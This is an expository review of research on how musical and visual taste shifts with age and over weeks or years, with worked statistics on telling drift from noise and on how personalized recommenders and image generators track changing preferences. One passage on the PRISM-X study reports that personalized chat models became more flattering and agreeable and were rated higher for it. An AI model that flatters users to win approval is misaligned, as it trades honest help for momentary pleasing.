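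In *A Cross-Sectional Study of Reminiscence Bumps for Music-Related Memories in Adulthood* (2020), 470 participants aged 18 to 82 saw the titles and artists of 111 chart songs from 1950 to 2015. They rated how familiar each song was, how many personal memories it evoked and how much they liked it. Memories and familiarity peaked for songs that came out when participants were around 14. In Neuroscience News' *Why We're Obsessed With Music From Our Youth*, the researchers explain that only participants over about 40 liked songs from their adolescence more than other songs. Younger adults sometimes rated songs from their adolescence lower than music from before they were born.

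If musical taste formed at 14 and then stayed fixed, people should already favor the music of their youth at 25. They may instead grow to like it in middle age, as nostalgia grows. Or the older participants may have grown up with songs that people of all ages like more.

Younger people's liking for old music may also come from their families. Krumhansl and Zupnick (2013), in *Cascading Reminiscence Bumps in Popular Music*, asked young adults about top hits from five and a half decades. Liking rose for music released during the participants' own lifetimes, but it also peaked for hits of the 1980s, when their parents were young. Krumhansl and Zupnick suggest that participants had heard this music at home as children. Liking peaked again for hits of the 1960s, possibly because the songs were good or because grandparents had passed them on to parents. Comparing young adults whose parents were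 of different ages would help distinguish these explanations, because a peak should shift with the parents' birth years if it comes from music heard at home, but not if it comes from the quality of the songs.

Where a person used to live also seems to affect their taste. *Environmental Changes and the Dynamics of Musical Identity* (2019) compared Spotify listeners who had moved between US states with similar listeners who had stayed, and found that both past and present surroundings were related to what people played. This is better evidence of lasting influence than a preference for old songs, because a song's age is the same wherever the listener has lived.

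### What people play as they get older

Listening logs record what people choose over years, without relying on memory or ratings. On Spotify, people of all ages mostly play new or recent music, though older listeners play older songs on average. *Universality of preference behaviors in online music-listener bipartite networks* (2022) reports a similar tendency among Chinese users, so it isn't limited to American pop.

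Nostalgia may explain some of this. In *Time after Time*, Hanson, Anderton and colleagues had 17,547 Spotify users label songs from their listening histories as nostalgic or not, and trained a classifier on the answers. They applied it to five and a half years of listening by about 400,000 people in four countries and found that people play personally nostalgic music more often as they age. The classifier was correct for 71% of the songs it marked as nostalgic but missed about half of all nostalgic songs. It missed more of them for older listeners, so these misses should make the rise with age look smaller than it is. However, the rise does not show that older people like other music less.

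The largest claims about age and breadth of taste come from *Soundtracks of Our Lives* (Golubovikj, Ferwerda and colleagues, 2025), which analyzed 15 years of data on more than 40,000 users of Last.fm, a service that records what its users play elsewhere. The University of Gothenburg's *We get less favourite songs as we age* says the data covered over 542 million plays of more than a million songs, and that listening broadens between adolescence and adulthood and then narrows. It also reports that older listeners share fewer favorites with people their own age. Nautilus' *Does Musical Taste Narrow with Age?* (2025) likewise described older people as listening to a narrower range of music.

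Golubovikj and colleagues write in their abstract that younger users listen broadly to contemporary popular music, while older users have "more elaborate and personalized listening habits." Personalized habits need not be narrow. A teenager who plays fifty chart acts and a 60-year-old who plays fifty obscure ones listen to the same number of artists, but the teenager will share far more favorites with friends.

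The study also can't have followed anyone from youth to old age, because its data cover only 15 years. Any contrast between teenagers and 65-year-olds therefore compares different people, although the University of Primorska's *Soundtracks of Our Lives* presents the study as tracking how taste evolves over the life span. Most users probably contributed much less than 15 years of data. They averaged roughly 13,500 plays each, which someone playing 30 songs a day would reach in about 15 months.

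*The Dynamics of Exploration on Spotify* (Mok, Way and colleagues, 2022) showed that the breadth of people's listening can rise or fall with age, depending on how researchers measure it. The study followed 100,000 paying US users from 2016 to 2019. Per 100 plays, listeners aged 18 to 24 heard about 16 different tracks and those aged 55 to 64 heard about 26, so older people explored more by that count. The study also measured how similar each person's tracks were, treating songs as similar if they often appeared on the same playlists. By this measure, people over 45 were the least diverse group, because they played more songs from a narrower range of music.

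The count of new tracks probably exaggerates how adventurous older listeners are. Mok and colleagues counted a track as a discovery the first time it appeared in a person's Spotify record for those years. If a 60-year-old played an album she had owned since 1985, every song on it would count as a discovery. The age gap in discoveries did come from tracks released before 2014, and for newer tracks the age groups were almost the same.

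The same people appear throughout these four years, so some of the results show change over time. The youngest group's listening was narrow at first and became more diverse, which agrees with the broadening in early adulthood that the Last.fm researchers describe. Four years is too short to show whether their listening will narrow again in middle age.

Recommendations may account for some of the listening recorded in the logs. In Jönköping University's *Our favourite songs don't disappear* (2025), Bruce Ferwerda, one of the Last.fm researchers, warns that algorithms may reinforce existing habits and leave older listeners in "nostalgic loops." If a service offers 60-year-olds the hits of their youth because other 60-year-olds play them, their listening will look more nostalgic even if their taste hasn't changed.

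### Age, birth year and calendar year

Even perfect records of what people like would leave a problem. A 60-year-old and a 20-year-old differ in age, but they also grew up in different decades. Following the 20-year-old until she turns 60 removes that difference, but by then forty years have passed and music has changed for everyone. Researchers call this the age-period-cohort problem, where period means the calendar year and cohort means the people born at about the same time. It arises because

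age = calendar year − birth year

In an invented survey, people rate classical music from 0 to 10 in 2000, and a new group does so in 2020.

| Survey year | Age 20 | Age 40 | Age 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 2 (born 1980) | 4 (born 1960) | 6 (born 1940) |
| 2020 | 2 (born 2000) | 4 (born 1980) | 6 (born 1960) |

At least two explanations fit the table. The obvious one is that liking rises by 0.1 with each year of age. The other is that aging has no effect, but each later birth year lowers liking by 0.1, perhaps because schools teach less classical music, and each calendar year raises everyone's liking by 0.1, perhaps because recordings get cheaper. Under the second explanation, people born in 1980 would still go from 2 to 4 between the surveys, and 20-year-olds would still score 2 both times.

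More surveys would not help. If liking depends on all three in straight lines,

liking = a × age + p × calendar year + c × birth year

then adding any number to a and c and subtracting it from p leaves every prediction unchanged. To choose between the explanations, researchers need an outside assumption or a direct measure of a cause, such as how much classical music each generation heard at school.

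*Age trends in musical preferences in adulthood 1* (2016) describes surveys from 1982, 1992 and 2002 in which liking for rock and similar styles fell after young adulthood each time. Aging explains this better than generation does, because a drop specific to one generation should have appeared at an age ten years higher in each new survey. A larger survey of more than 254,000 people aged 12 to 65 is consistent with this. Liking for intense and contemporary styles, such as rock and hip hop, peaked in adolescence, while liking for classical and country was higher at older ages. Tastes shift even within the teens. In *Online Music Listening Culture of Kids and Adolescents* (2019), pop had its largest share of listening at ages 13 to 14 and rock at 15 to 16.

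Generations differ too. CultureCase (2025), a website that summarizes research on culture, describes four decades of French surveys in which people were especially attached to the genres that were prominent when they were young. Tastes may also change with the times. CultureCase's *Changing patterns of musical tastes* (2016) reports that Americans expressed fewer dislikes across most of 18 musical styles in 2012 than in 1993. Dislike of rap and heavy metal among college-educated young adults showed some of the largest declines. Those young adults had been children in 1993, so the change could reflect a new generation rather than a change in anyone's taste.

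A personalized creative model might use older people's preferences to predict what a younger user will want later. Whether this works depends on why their tastes differ. Suppose today's 60-year-olds choose classical music far more often than a 30-year-old user does. If aging caused the difference, their choices are a reasonable guide to what the user will enjoy in thirty years. If they like classical music because they grew up with it, the user's taste may never change in that way.

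## How far taste moves in weeks and years, and how to tell change from noise

Most research on taste and age compares different people, but measuring how far one person's taste moves requires questioning that person more than once. People's answers change even within a week or two, but part of the difference is noise rather than a change in taste. Someone might rate a record 5 in a good mood and 4 when tired, or choose almost at random between two pictures they like equally.

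### Ranking the same pictures two weeks apart

Pugach, Leder and Graham (2017), in *How Stable Are Human Aesthetic Preferences Across the Lifespan?*, asked 76 people aged 3 to 99 to rank the eight pictures in each of four sets from least to most favorite. The sets contained landscape paintings, photographs of the same places, painted portraits, and photographs of the same sitters. Two weeks later, participants ranked the pictures again without advance notice.

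The researchers calculated the average number of places a picture had moved and subtracted it from 4. A score of 4 means the order stayed the same, and 0 means it reversed completely. Two random orders score 1.37 on average.

| Group | People | Stability | Average places moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 3–6 | 13 | 1.94 | 2.06 |
| Ages 7–9 | 9 | 2.80 | 1.20 |
| Ages 11–16 | 11 | 2.68 | 1.32 |
| Undergraduates, 20–22 | 16 | 2.93 | 1.07 |
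| Adults over 30 (average 41) | 12 | 2.79 | 1.21 |
| Elderly (average 74) | 15 | 2.31 | 1.69 |

Every group ranked the pictures more consistently than chance, but even the undergraduates moved each picture by about one place. Pugach and colleagues conclude that young adults' taste is more stable than its reputation suggests, and older people's less so. But the groups were small, and each person was tested at only one age. The elderly participants also lived in Vienna, and everyone else in the United States.

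Rankings can be unstable even when taste hasn't changed. A four-year-old who loses track of what "most favorite" means will produce two different rankings even if she still likes the same things. Pugach and colleagues suggest that people need cognitive control, the ability to adapt their thinking to a situation, to apply the same standard twice. If so, the age differences may mostly reflect how consistently people can do the task.

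The stability score can also exaggerate small changes and miss large ones. If Nora likes four landscapes almost equally, a slight change of mood can reorder them. If she comes to like all eight half as much, the order stays the same and she gets a perfect score.

Pugach and colleagues also report an average rank correlation of only 0.27 between sessions, where 1 means identical rankings, and infer that preference judgments become unreliable within days. That figure is hard to reconcile with their stability scores, which show that pictures moved an average of 1.44 places across all participants. Movement of that size would normally give a correlation of about 0.6 to 0.7. For example, if four pictures move two places and four move one, the correlation is 0.76. The stability scores therefore seem a better guide to this experiment than the correlation.

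### Longer gaps and forgotten pictures

Other studies that Pugach and colleagues review found correlations near that higher range. Students' ratings of facial attractiveness had a correlation of 0.74 over one week. The psychologist McManus found that preferences for rectangles of different proportions vary widely between people and are unrelated to personality. Nine adults who judged simple shapes about five months apart had average correlations of about 0.6 to 0.7. In an earlier study, four adults were fairly consistent over about two years, although the test procedure differed somewhat between sessions. These samples are tiny, and the stability of preferences for rectangles may be a poor guide to the stability of musical taste.

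One experiment in the review deliberately shifted young adults' preferences through repeated viewing. They came to favor familiar faces but new natural scenes, and both shifts had disappeared a week later. The experiments on whether liking spreads to new works measured this spread only during or just after a single session, so they could not have detected whether it later disappeared too.

Studies of dementia make it less likely that people's tastes seem stable only because they remember their earlier answers and repeat them. *Aesthetic Preference for Negatively-Valenced Artworks Remains Stable in Pathological Aging* (Kliem, Forster and Leder, 2022) describes earlier experiments in which people with Alzheimer's disease ranked pictures about as consistently as healthy people of the same age, despite remembering the pictures poorly. Photographs of faces were an exception. Researchers also found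 similar stability in people with frontotemporal dementia, and in a study that used artworks hanging in a gallery.

Kliem and colleagues' own experiment gave more mixed results. Fifteen people with Alzheimer's disease and 15 matched controls ranked artworks with positive, neutral and negative emotional content, then ranked them again two weeks later. The controls recognized 85% of the works, while the patients did no better than chance. The patients' rankings were as stable as the controls' for negative works but less stable for positive and neutral ones. The results show that people can rank pictures consistently without remembering them. But with only 15 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between the groups, so it does not prove that dementia doesn't change taste.

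### Three weeks of Picasso

*Hedonic Preferences to Audio and Visual Stimulation in Seniors with Cognitive Impairments* covers 212 older adults, with and without dementia, who rated the same items once a week for three weeks on a scale from 0 to 6. Of these, 88 rated images of Picasso's paintings, 146 rated color cards, and 46 rated clips of avant-garde music. Average liking did not change significantly for any of the three, which agrees with Smith's finding that a few viewings of a picture have little effect on liking.

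Individual ratings changed in ways the averages didn't show. By the third week, some people who began with low ratings gave higher ones, and some who began with high ratings gave lower ones. The study suggests that familiarity may have raised liking for some people while boredom lowered it for others.

Noise alone would produce the same pattern. People with unusually high first ratings include many who were in a generous mood that day, and their next ratings will tend to be lower. Suppose that 70% of the variation in ratings reflects real differences between people and 30% is noise. People who start one point above average will then be about 0.7 points above it in the second week, even if nobody's liking has changed. They should still be about 0.7 points above average in the third week, because the noise in their first ratings doesn't carry over. If boredom were growing, their ratings would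 probably keep falling. Comparing second- and third-week ratings for people who started high or low would therefore help distinguish boredom from noise.

A statistical model that gave each person their own starting level and trend fitted the study's data better overall than simpler models did, which is some evidence of real individual change. However, the researcher chose the analysis after seeing the data and advises caution because some samples were small.

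### Why two sessions are not enough

Lawendowski had 88 students in Poland rate 14 musical genres twice, five months apart. Correlations between the two sets of ratings ranged from 0.53 for soul and funk to 0.75 for classical music and soundtracks. Lawendowski takes this as a sign that musical taste has deeper causes than current mood. That may be right, but the correlations don't measure how much taste changed over the five months.

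A correlation between two sessions depends on both reliability and stability. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences and not from noise. Stability is the correlation that researchers would find between the sessions if they could measure taste perfectly. If reliability is the same both times,

correlation = reliability × stability

The correlation of 0.75 for classical music could reflect a reliability of 0.75 with no change in taste, perfect measurement with a stability of 0.75, or any combination in between.

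A third session can separate the two, because noise affects a comparison equally however far apart the sessions are, whereas drift builds up over time. Let R be the reliability, S₁₂ the stability from the first session to the second, and S₂₃ the stability from the second to the third. The three correlations are

r₁₂ = R × S₁₂

r₂₃ = R × S₂₃

r₁₃ = R × S₁₂ × S₂₃

With a reliability of 0.7 and a stability of 0.9 in each interval, r₁₂ and r₂₃ are both 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, and r₁₃ is 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.567. A researcher who sees only the correlations can work backward:

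R = r₁₂ × r₂₃ / r₁₃ = 0.63 × 0.63 / 0.567 = 0.7

S₁₂ = r₁₃ / r₂₃ = 0.567 / 0.63 = 0.9

Other combinations would produce the same correlation between neighboring sessions but a different one between the first and third.

| Reliability | Stability per interval | Neighboring sessions | First and third sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.567 |
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.441 |
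| 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.397 |

The calculation assumes that reliability is the same in all three sessions, that the noise in one session is unrelated to the noise in the others, and that taste in the third session depends on taste in the first only through taste in the second. People who remember and repeat their old answers break the second assumption, so their taste will look steadier than it is.

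Satiation can violate this last assumption. Suppose many people overplay certain records just before the second session and recover by the third. The first and third sessions will then agree better than either does with the second, and the formula will give a stability above 1, which is impossible. A milder case would make reliability look lower, because the method counts temporary change as noise.

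The method also needs many participants. With 88 people, a correlation of 0.63 has a standard error of about 0.065, as large as the gap between 0.63 and 0.567 used to detect the drift. With 1,000 people, the standard error falls to about 0.02.

Even a perfect estimate of stability would miss a change that everyone shares. If every participant's liking for jazz rose by one point, the correlations between earlier and later ratings would stay the same. Researchers also have to compare average ratings, but those can also shift because people have started using the scale differently.

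### Detecting change in one person

A test that works for a group may still be too noisy for an individual. In *A new conception of visual aesthetic sensitivity* (2020), Corradi, Chuquichambi and colleagues had people rate simple designs and estimated how strongly each person's liking depended on four features. These estimates correspond to the weights w in Nora's taste. They then repeated the test and calculated how much one of a person's weights would have to change before noise became an unlikely explanation.

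| Feature | Average weight | Spread between people (standard deviation) | Smallest detectable change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curved contours | 0.94 | 0.96 | 1.69 |
| Symmetry | 0.97 | 0.82 | 1.47 |
| Complexity | 1.19 | 0.73 | 1.90 |
| Balance | 0.70 | 1.64 | 3.87 |

For every feature, the smallest detectable change is larger than the typical difference between people. Someone with an average weight on complexity would have to drop from 1.19 to below −0.71, from clearly liking complex designs to disliking them, before the change could be detected. Seven of the 91 participants exceeded the threshold for symmetry and five exceeded it for complexity. About five would do so for each feature by chance alone.

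Smaller shifts can show up in a group's average. The average weight on complexity fell by 0.29 between the two tests, more than chance would easily explain, although Corradi and colleagues attribute the fall to a few people. They consider the test's reliability at least adequate for contour and balance and moderate for the other two features, and suggest using roughly twice as many designs per feature as the current 20 to 24. If the noise in each rating is independent, doubling the designs would lower the thresholds by about 30%. The threshold for complexity would still be about 1.3, well above the spread between people.

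### Following the same people for years

A panel study surveys the same people repeatedly over months or years. *From death metal to R&B?* (2010) surveyed 236 Dutch adolescents and young adults three times in 21 months. Each time, they named their three favorite artists and rated a range of genres, which the researchers grouped into five styles: pop, urban, elite, rock and dance. The researchers compared each person's ratings across the three surveys.

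Favorite artists changed often. Correlations ranged from 0.41 to 0.67 for genres and from 0.77 to 0.86 for styles. Older participants were more consistent. The researchers conclude that musical taste is already well developed in early adolescence and becomes firmer afterward.

People may well replace their favorite works while their broader taste stays put, but the three measures could also give that impression because some are noisier than others. An artist who slips from third place to fourth disappears from a top-three list, even if the person likes the artist almost as much as before. A style score combines several genre ratings, so some of their noise cancels out. If each rating has a reliability of 0.5, the average of three comparable ratings has a reliability of 0.75. Styles could therefore look more stable than genres even if both drifted at the same rate.

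Shared opinions can raise these correlations too. If nearly everyone rates pop above opera at every survey, each person's ratings will look consistent for reasons that have little to do with individual taste. To measure individual drift, researchers could subtract the group's average rating for each genre from each person's ratings, then apply the three-session calculation to what remains.

One longer panel, *I Can See Clearly Now*, surveyed 900 Dutch participants six times between early adolescence and young adulthood. It examines how music preferences relate to how clear a sense people have of who they are. It doesn't aim to separate drift from noise, though six surveys could in principle support that analysis.

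Some well-known research on cultural taste over decades can't measure individual drift because each survey samples different people. Rossman and Peterson (2015), in *The Instability of Omnivorous Cultural Taste Over Time*, used a US government survey to count how many of ten musical genres people liked. The median was two in 1982, three in 1992, and two again in 2002 and 2008. Earlier researchers had taken the rise up to 1992 as evidence that Americans were becoming cultural omnivores, people who enjoy a wide range of culture. Rossman and Peterson conclude that the broadening was either a fad or a result of changes in the survey. The survey listed 14 genres in 1982, 20 in 1992, 21 in 2002 and 14 in 2008. They compared only the ten genres that appeared every time, but a longer list could still affect how people answer.

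In *What are the temporal dynamics of taste?*, Ma (2021) analyzed the same survey up to 2012, with 20,957 respondents aged 20 to 69. The number of genres people liked rose with age, fastest in early adulthood, and leveled off late in life. It also jumped in the 1990s and was higher than expected among baby boomers. These results are population averages, so they can miss changes in individuals. If equal numbers of jazz and rock fans switched to the other genre, the averages would not move.

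Most of the evidence on individuals therefore covers weeks or months, with a few longer studies. It suggests that people keep much of their taste over a year or two, but it doesn't give a reliable rate of drift. Even slow drift would matter over a long period. If stability were 0.9 a year and changes kept accumulating at that rate, it would fall to about 0.35 after ten years. If people instead have a permanent core of taste with smaller changes around it, stability would level off well above that. The two patterns look alike over short periods, so telling them apart would take more than three sessions, spread over many years.

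PRISM-X covers two years, but it concerns people's stated preferences about how AI systems should behave, which may change at a different rate from taste in music or art. A better study of aesthetic drift would have the same people judge familiar and new works every year. It would repeat some works within each session to measure noise directly, and record what people had seen or heard between sessions. Changes in how much people liked the new works would show whether taste itself had moved.

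## How a personalized model follows a changing taste

A personalized model learns from a person's past ratings, so it needs a rule for how much the older ones should count. With many ratings, the random errors largely cancel out, but some of the ratings reflect a taste the person no longer has. The latest few ratings are up to date but noisy. The right balance depends on how fast taste drifts, which is still uncertain.

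### How many ratings to keep

A simple case shows how the balance works. Suppose Nora's liking for jazz follows a random walk, which means that it moves up or down by a small random amount between one rating and the next. These steps have a variance of q. Each rating equals her true liking at that moment plus noise with a variance of r. If a system estimates her current liking by averaging her last n ratings, the average squared error is

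error = r/n + q(n − 1)(2n − 1)/(6n)

The r/n part comes from noise and shrinks as n grows. The rest comes from drift, because the older ratings were made before the later steps in her taste. Only one of the n ratings reflects the latest step, so the average misses (n − 1)/n of it. The average misses (n − 2)/n of the step before that, and so on down to 1/n of the oldest. Squaring these fractions, adding them up and multiplying by q gives the drift part.

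With r = 1 and q = 0.01, a typical rating is off by about one point and a typical step is a tenth of a point.

| Ratings averaged (n) | Error from noise | Error from drift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| 17 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.34 |

The best window is 17 ratings. Averaging 100 ratings removes almost all the noise, but the result is less accurate than an average of five.

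In general, the best window is about √(3r/q). It would shrink to about 6 ratings if the drift variance q were ten times larger, and grow to about 55 if q were ten times smaller. A rough estimate of q is enough, because an error of a factor of four changes the window by only a factor of two. Windows of 10 and 30 ratings both have an error of about 0.13, not much worse than the best.

### Forgetting gradually

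A window of 17 gives the 17th most recent rating full weight and the 18th none. The Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a moving quantity from noisy measurements, lets old ratings fade instead. After each rating, it moves the estimate part of the way toward the new value:

new estimate = old estimate + K × (rating − old estimate)

The fraction K is called the gain. It depends on P, the variance of the system's uncertainty about Nora's liking just before the rating arrives:

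K = P / (P + r)

A rating reduces the uncertainty from P to Pr/(P + r), and the next step of drift adds q. After many ratings these two effects balance, which gives

P = (q + √(q² + 4qr)) / 2

With the same numbers as before, P is about 0.105 and K about 0.095. If the estimate is 4 and Nora gives a 6, the new estimate is 4.19. Each new rating reduces the weight of all earlier ones by 9.5%, so a rating loses half its weight after about seven more ratings. The error is 0.095, about 14% lower than with the best window. If the steps and the noise are normally distributed, no other way of using the ratings has a smaller average error.

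The filter can also account for breaks in rating. If Nora stops for the time she would normally take to give 50 ratings, her taste keeps drifting and the uncertainty grows by 50 × 0.01 = 0.5. The gain for her next rating is then about 0.37, so it counts nearly four times as much as usual. A window of 17 ratings makes no such adjustment, even if all 17 date from before the break.

The weak point is the assumption that taste follows a random walk, which can drift any distance from where it began. If part of a person's taste is permanent, old ratings always remain somewhat informative. In the extreme case where Nora's taste doesn't change at all, a gain of 0.095 leaves an error of 0.05 no matter how many ratings she gives, while a plain average of 100 ratings has an error of 0.01.

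### Satiation mistaken for drift

Satiation, a temporary drop in liking after too much exposure, is neither noise nor drift, but a window and a basic Kalman filter both treat the low ratings it causes as some mixture of the two. Suppose a system correctly estimates Nora's liking at 7 for jazz and 6 for pop, on a scale from 0 to 10, and so makes mostly jazz for her. After hearing so much of it, she rates every jazz track 4, although a two-week break would bring her back to 7. With a gain of 0.095, the estimate for jazz falls to 6.71, 6.46, 6.22, 6.01 and then 5.82. After five ratings it is below the estimate for pop, and the system switches to making mostly pop.

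Nora recovers during the break, but the system is no longer making jazz, so no new ratings can correct its estimate. A single jazz track rated 7 would raise the estimate only to 5.93, still below pop. The system would need two such ratings to return to jazz.

Faster forgetting makes this mistake more likely, so a system well suited to a fast-changing taste will also be the quickest to drop a style its user is only tired of. With a gain of 0.27, which would be right if the drift variance were 0.1, the system drops jazz after two low ratings. With a gain of 0.031, which would be right for a variance of 0.001, it drops jazz after 13.

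The system can fix this by estimating satiation separately, from how much of a style Nora has heard recently. Low ratings after a week of heavy listening would then lower its estimate of her lasting taste only slightly. It could check whether her taste had drifted by offering jazz again after a break. She would rate it about 4 if her taste had drifted and about 7 if she had only been tired of it. With noise of one point, a single rating would usually be enough to tell.

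### A model with the exposure curve built in

Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin (2023), in *Ex2Vec*, built a music model along these lines from listening on Deezer. It represents every listener and every track as a point in space, and the distance between them stands for how unfamiliar or complex the track seems to that listener. Each play brings the track closer for a while:

distance now = starting distance − λ × (sum over past plays of 1/√(time since the play + c))

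Here λ sets how strongly a play affects this listener, and the constant c keeps the effect of a very recent play from becoming enormous. The distance cannot fall below zero. Predicted interest is a quadratic function of distance that peaks at a moderate value, so a track can be too strange or too familiar to interest the listener much.

In an invented example, time is measured in hours, λ and c are both 1, and interest is −(distance − 6)², which peaks at 0 when the distance is 6. A record starts at a distance of 8 from Nora, and she plays it ten times in one evening.

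| Time since the ten plays | Distance | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| Before any plays | 8.0 | −4.0 |
| 3 hours | 3.0 | −9.0 |
| 8 hours | 4.7 | −1.8 |
| 24 hours | 6.0 | 0.0 |
| 99 hours | 7.0 | −1.0 |
| 399 hours (about 17 days) | 7.5 | −2.3 |

Right after the ten plays, Nora is sick of the record. A day later she likes it more than she did at first, and over the following weeks that gain slowly fades. Her point in the space has not moved, so tiring of this record does not lower her predicted interest in other records. Curmei and colleagues modeled mere exposure by moving the listener toward whatever she hears. Sguerra and colleagues object that this also moves her away from what she already liked, although a person can enjoy both the Beatles and the Rolling Stones.

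The test of Ex2Vec covered 878 tracks released in August 2022 and about 3,600 listeners. Each time a track came on, the model predicted whether the person would play more than 80% of it. Its balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on plays and on skips so that guessing scores 50%, was 64.3%. Predicting that the person would do the same as last time scored 59.9%, the best of the four alternatives. The test doesn't show that the exposure curve caused the improvement, because it didn't include a version of Ex2Vec without the curve. Some of the gain may come from learning which tracks suit which listeners.

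Ex2Vec would also need changes before it could help a generator. In the model, playing a track changes the listener's predicted liking for that track only, which Sguerra and colleagues list as a limitation. Since a generator rarely repeats a song, the model would almost never predict satiation. It would have to count exposure to a style or a feature rather than to a track. Ex2Vec gives each listener a single fixed position, learned from all of the training data, so it represents temporary changes in liking but not drift.

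### What image generators store

Published methods for fitting an image generator to one person's taste mostly ignore when that person made each choice. Bai and colleagues fit a person's 50 weights to all of her choices equally, so a choice from three years ago counts as much as yesterday's. The weights predict about 77% of held-out choices, but the researchers repeated the split into training and test data three times, so the test choices were not simply each person's latest ones. Testing on the latest choices would show whether old data had become misleading.

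The system could easily forget old choices by making each one count for less as it ages, but that would leave it with less evidence. If a choice loses half its weight after seven more, a whole history is worth only about 20 equally weighted choices, from which the system has to estimate 50 weights. That may still be enough. Bai and colleagues grouped people by how many training choices they had, and even in the group with 11 to 20, personal weights were at least 5.5 percentage points more accurate than weights shared by everyone. Their full method also moves each person's weights toward the population average when evidence is scarce, so a system that forgot quickly would tend to treat Nora as more typical than she is.

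*Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues, 2026) presents PAMELA, a system that predicts how a person will rate an image. It bases the prediction on the image, its prompt, the person's demographic details and an embedding of the person's taste, which it learns for each user. For the paper, roughly 200 people gave about 70,000 ratings to 5,077 AI-generated images, with 15 people rating each image. Like Bai and colleagues' weights, PAMELA does not use the date of a rating.

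For someone new, PAMELA needs 15 rated images. It averages the numerical descriptions of those images, giving more weight to the ones the person rated highly, and finds the five people in its training data with the most similar averages. It then blends those five people's embeddings. Repeating this procedure with Nora's latest 15 ratings could also keep her embedding up to date, which would amount to using a window of 15, but Maerten and colleagues did not test that. The procedure would also describe her only as a mixture of people in the training data, so it would miss a move toward a taste that none of them had.

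PAMELA's predictions are often wrong. Given two images, it identified which one a new person had rated higher 66.3% of the time, compared with 64.3% for the best model of general appeal. When two people disagreed about a pair, it was right 61.4% of the time for people in its training data and 55.2% for new people, where guessing would score 50%. Accuracy rose to nearly 80% when Maerten and colleagues left out pairs with similar ratings. They take this as a sign that small differences in ratings are mostly noise. Noise is probably part of the explanation, but pairs with a large gap in ratings would be easier to predict even without it.

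The researchers also used PAMELA to improve prompts for an image generator and asked six of the original raters to compare the results. Based on the published scores, a rater would choose an image made for her over one made for another rater about 54% of the time, and over the image from the original prompt about 57% of the time. A modest drift in taste could cancel a benefit this small.

*PrefGen* (Mo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a multimodal language model to turn a set of images that a person has liked and disliked, usually 6 to 14 in training, into an embedding that guides the image generator. A different set of images produces a different embedding, without retraining. To illustrate this, Mo and colleagues divided one user's history into successive periods and generated "a beautiful landscape" from each. The colors and mood of the landscapes changed along with the user's likes.

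This is a window, like averaging the last n ratings, and it is the most direct treatment of drift among these image systems. However, Mo and colleagues report no scores for it, so it is unclear whether recent images predict a person's next choice better than the whole history does. Most of the training data came from about 50,000 simulated users, and Mo and colleagues instructed the language model playing them to treat their preferences as "stable and consistent." The part of the system that predicts likes was right 98.7% of the time for simulated users but only 53.1% for real ones. Human experts who saw the same real histories were right 57.6% of the time. Because real choices are so hard to predict from these histories, a short window of them may contain too little information to show that a taste has changed.

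### The same people two years later

According to *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Leqi and colleagues, 2026), chat systems usually store preferences as text, by adding a user's custom instructions or a summary of earlier conversations to the prompt. Text is easier than an embedding for users to edit when their taste changes. Nora could delete a line saying that she prefers pop, but she couldn't tell which numbers in an embedding to change.

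Their experiment brought back 530 of the 1,500 people who had rated AI responses in 2023 and written a few sentences on how they wanted AI systems to behave. The returning participants came from 52 countries. Over the two years, the share of them who used language models daily had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%, yet 92% agreed that their old statement still reflected their preferences.

That figure probably overstates how stable they were. People saw their old statement before judging it, which makes agreement easy, and a broad statement can remain true while more specific preferences change. When people could edit the text, 46.8% did. Kirk and colleagues call the edits small, but they averaged 121 characters, about the length of one sentence, and the statements had only two to five sentences. Asking people to write a new statement without seeing the old one would be a stricter test.

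The participants then talked with four versions of a language model without knowing which was which. One was generic. Another had additional training on everyone's pooled 2023 ratings, and a third had similar training plus an embedding for each person. The last had a written description of the person in its prompt.

| Version | Share choosing its opening response | Rating after the conversation, compared with generic (0–100 scale) |
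|---|---|---|
| Individual fine-tuning | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled fine-tuning | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Generic model | 22.0% | 0 |
| Description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Pooled training accounted for about three quarters of the improvement in ratings, and individual training added only 1.5 points. When people ranked the versions after full conversations, the difference between individual and pooled training was not statistically significant.

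The gain may be so small because people want mostly the same things from a chat system, or because about 45 ratings each are too few to learn what sets them apart. The ratings were also two years old, so drift could have erased part of the advantage. The experiment can't separate these causes, because no version learned from new ratings. If training on ratings from 2025 had produced a much larger individual gain, drift would have been the likely explanation.

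The poor result for written descriptions is also hard to interpret. That version gave the shortest responses, and the odds that people would choose an opening response rose by 57% with each extra 100 characters. Kirk and colleagues used small models and think that prompting probably works better with the most capable ones. The fine-tuned versions were also more flattering and agreeable, and people rated conversations higher when they contained more flattery and agreement. A system that follows ratings closely will learn what pleases people at the moment along with their lasting preferences.

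All of this concerns conversation, and people may agree much more on what makes a helpful answer than on what makes a good painting. Bai and colleagues found a larger benefit from personal weights for images, although the two studies measured it differently.

### Asking people or watching them

Kirk and colleagues also surveyed participants about six ways a system could learn their preferences. Participants gave active methods, such as rating responses or stating preferences, an average acceptability of 74.2 out of 100. Passive methods, which infer preferences from things like chat history or personality, averaged 52.5. Chat history fell in the middle because people found it useful but felt it gave them less control.

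Active methods work less well for following drift, because they depend on the person to report it. Nora may not notice that she has been choosing jazz more often, and few people would rate songs every week for years. A passive system would pick up the change, but it could also mistake the effects of a busy month or a flatmate's playlist for a change in taste. As a compromise, the system could watch for a possible change and then ask about it.

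### Simulated users

Testing a model on real people for years is expensive, so researchers often use language models to play the users. Kirk and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant from their profile. GPT-4o ranked the four versions in nearly the same order as the real people did, but it was much worse at predicting individual preferences. It picked a participant's favorite version 40% of the time when it read that person's actual conversations and 32% of the time when it held its own, compared with 25% for guessing. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favorite in only 69% of cases.

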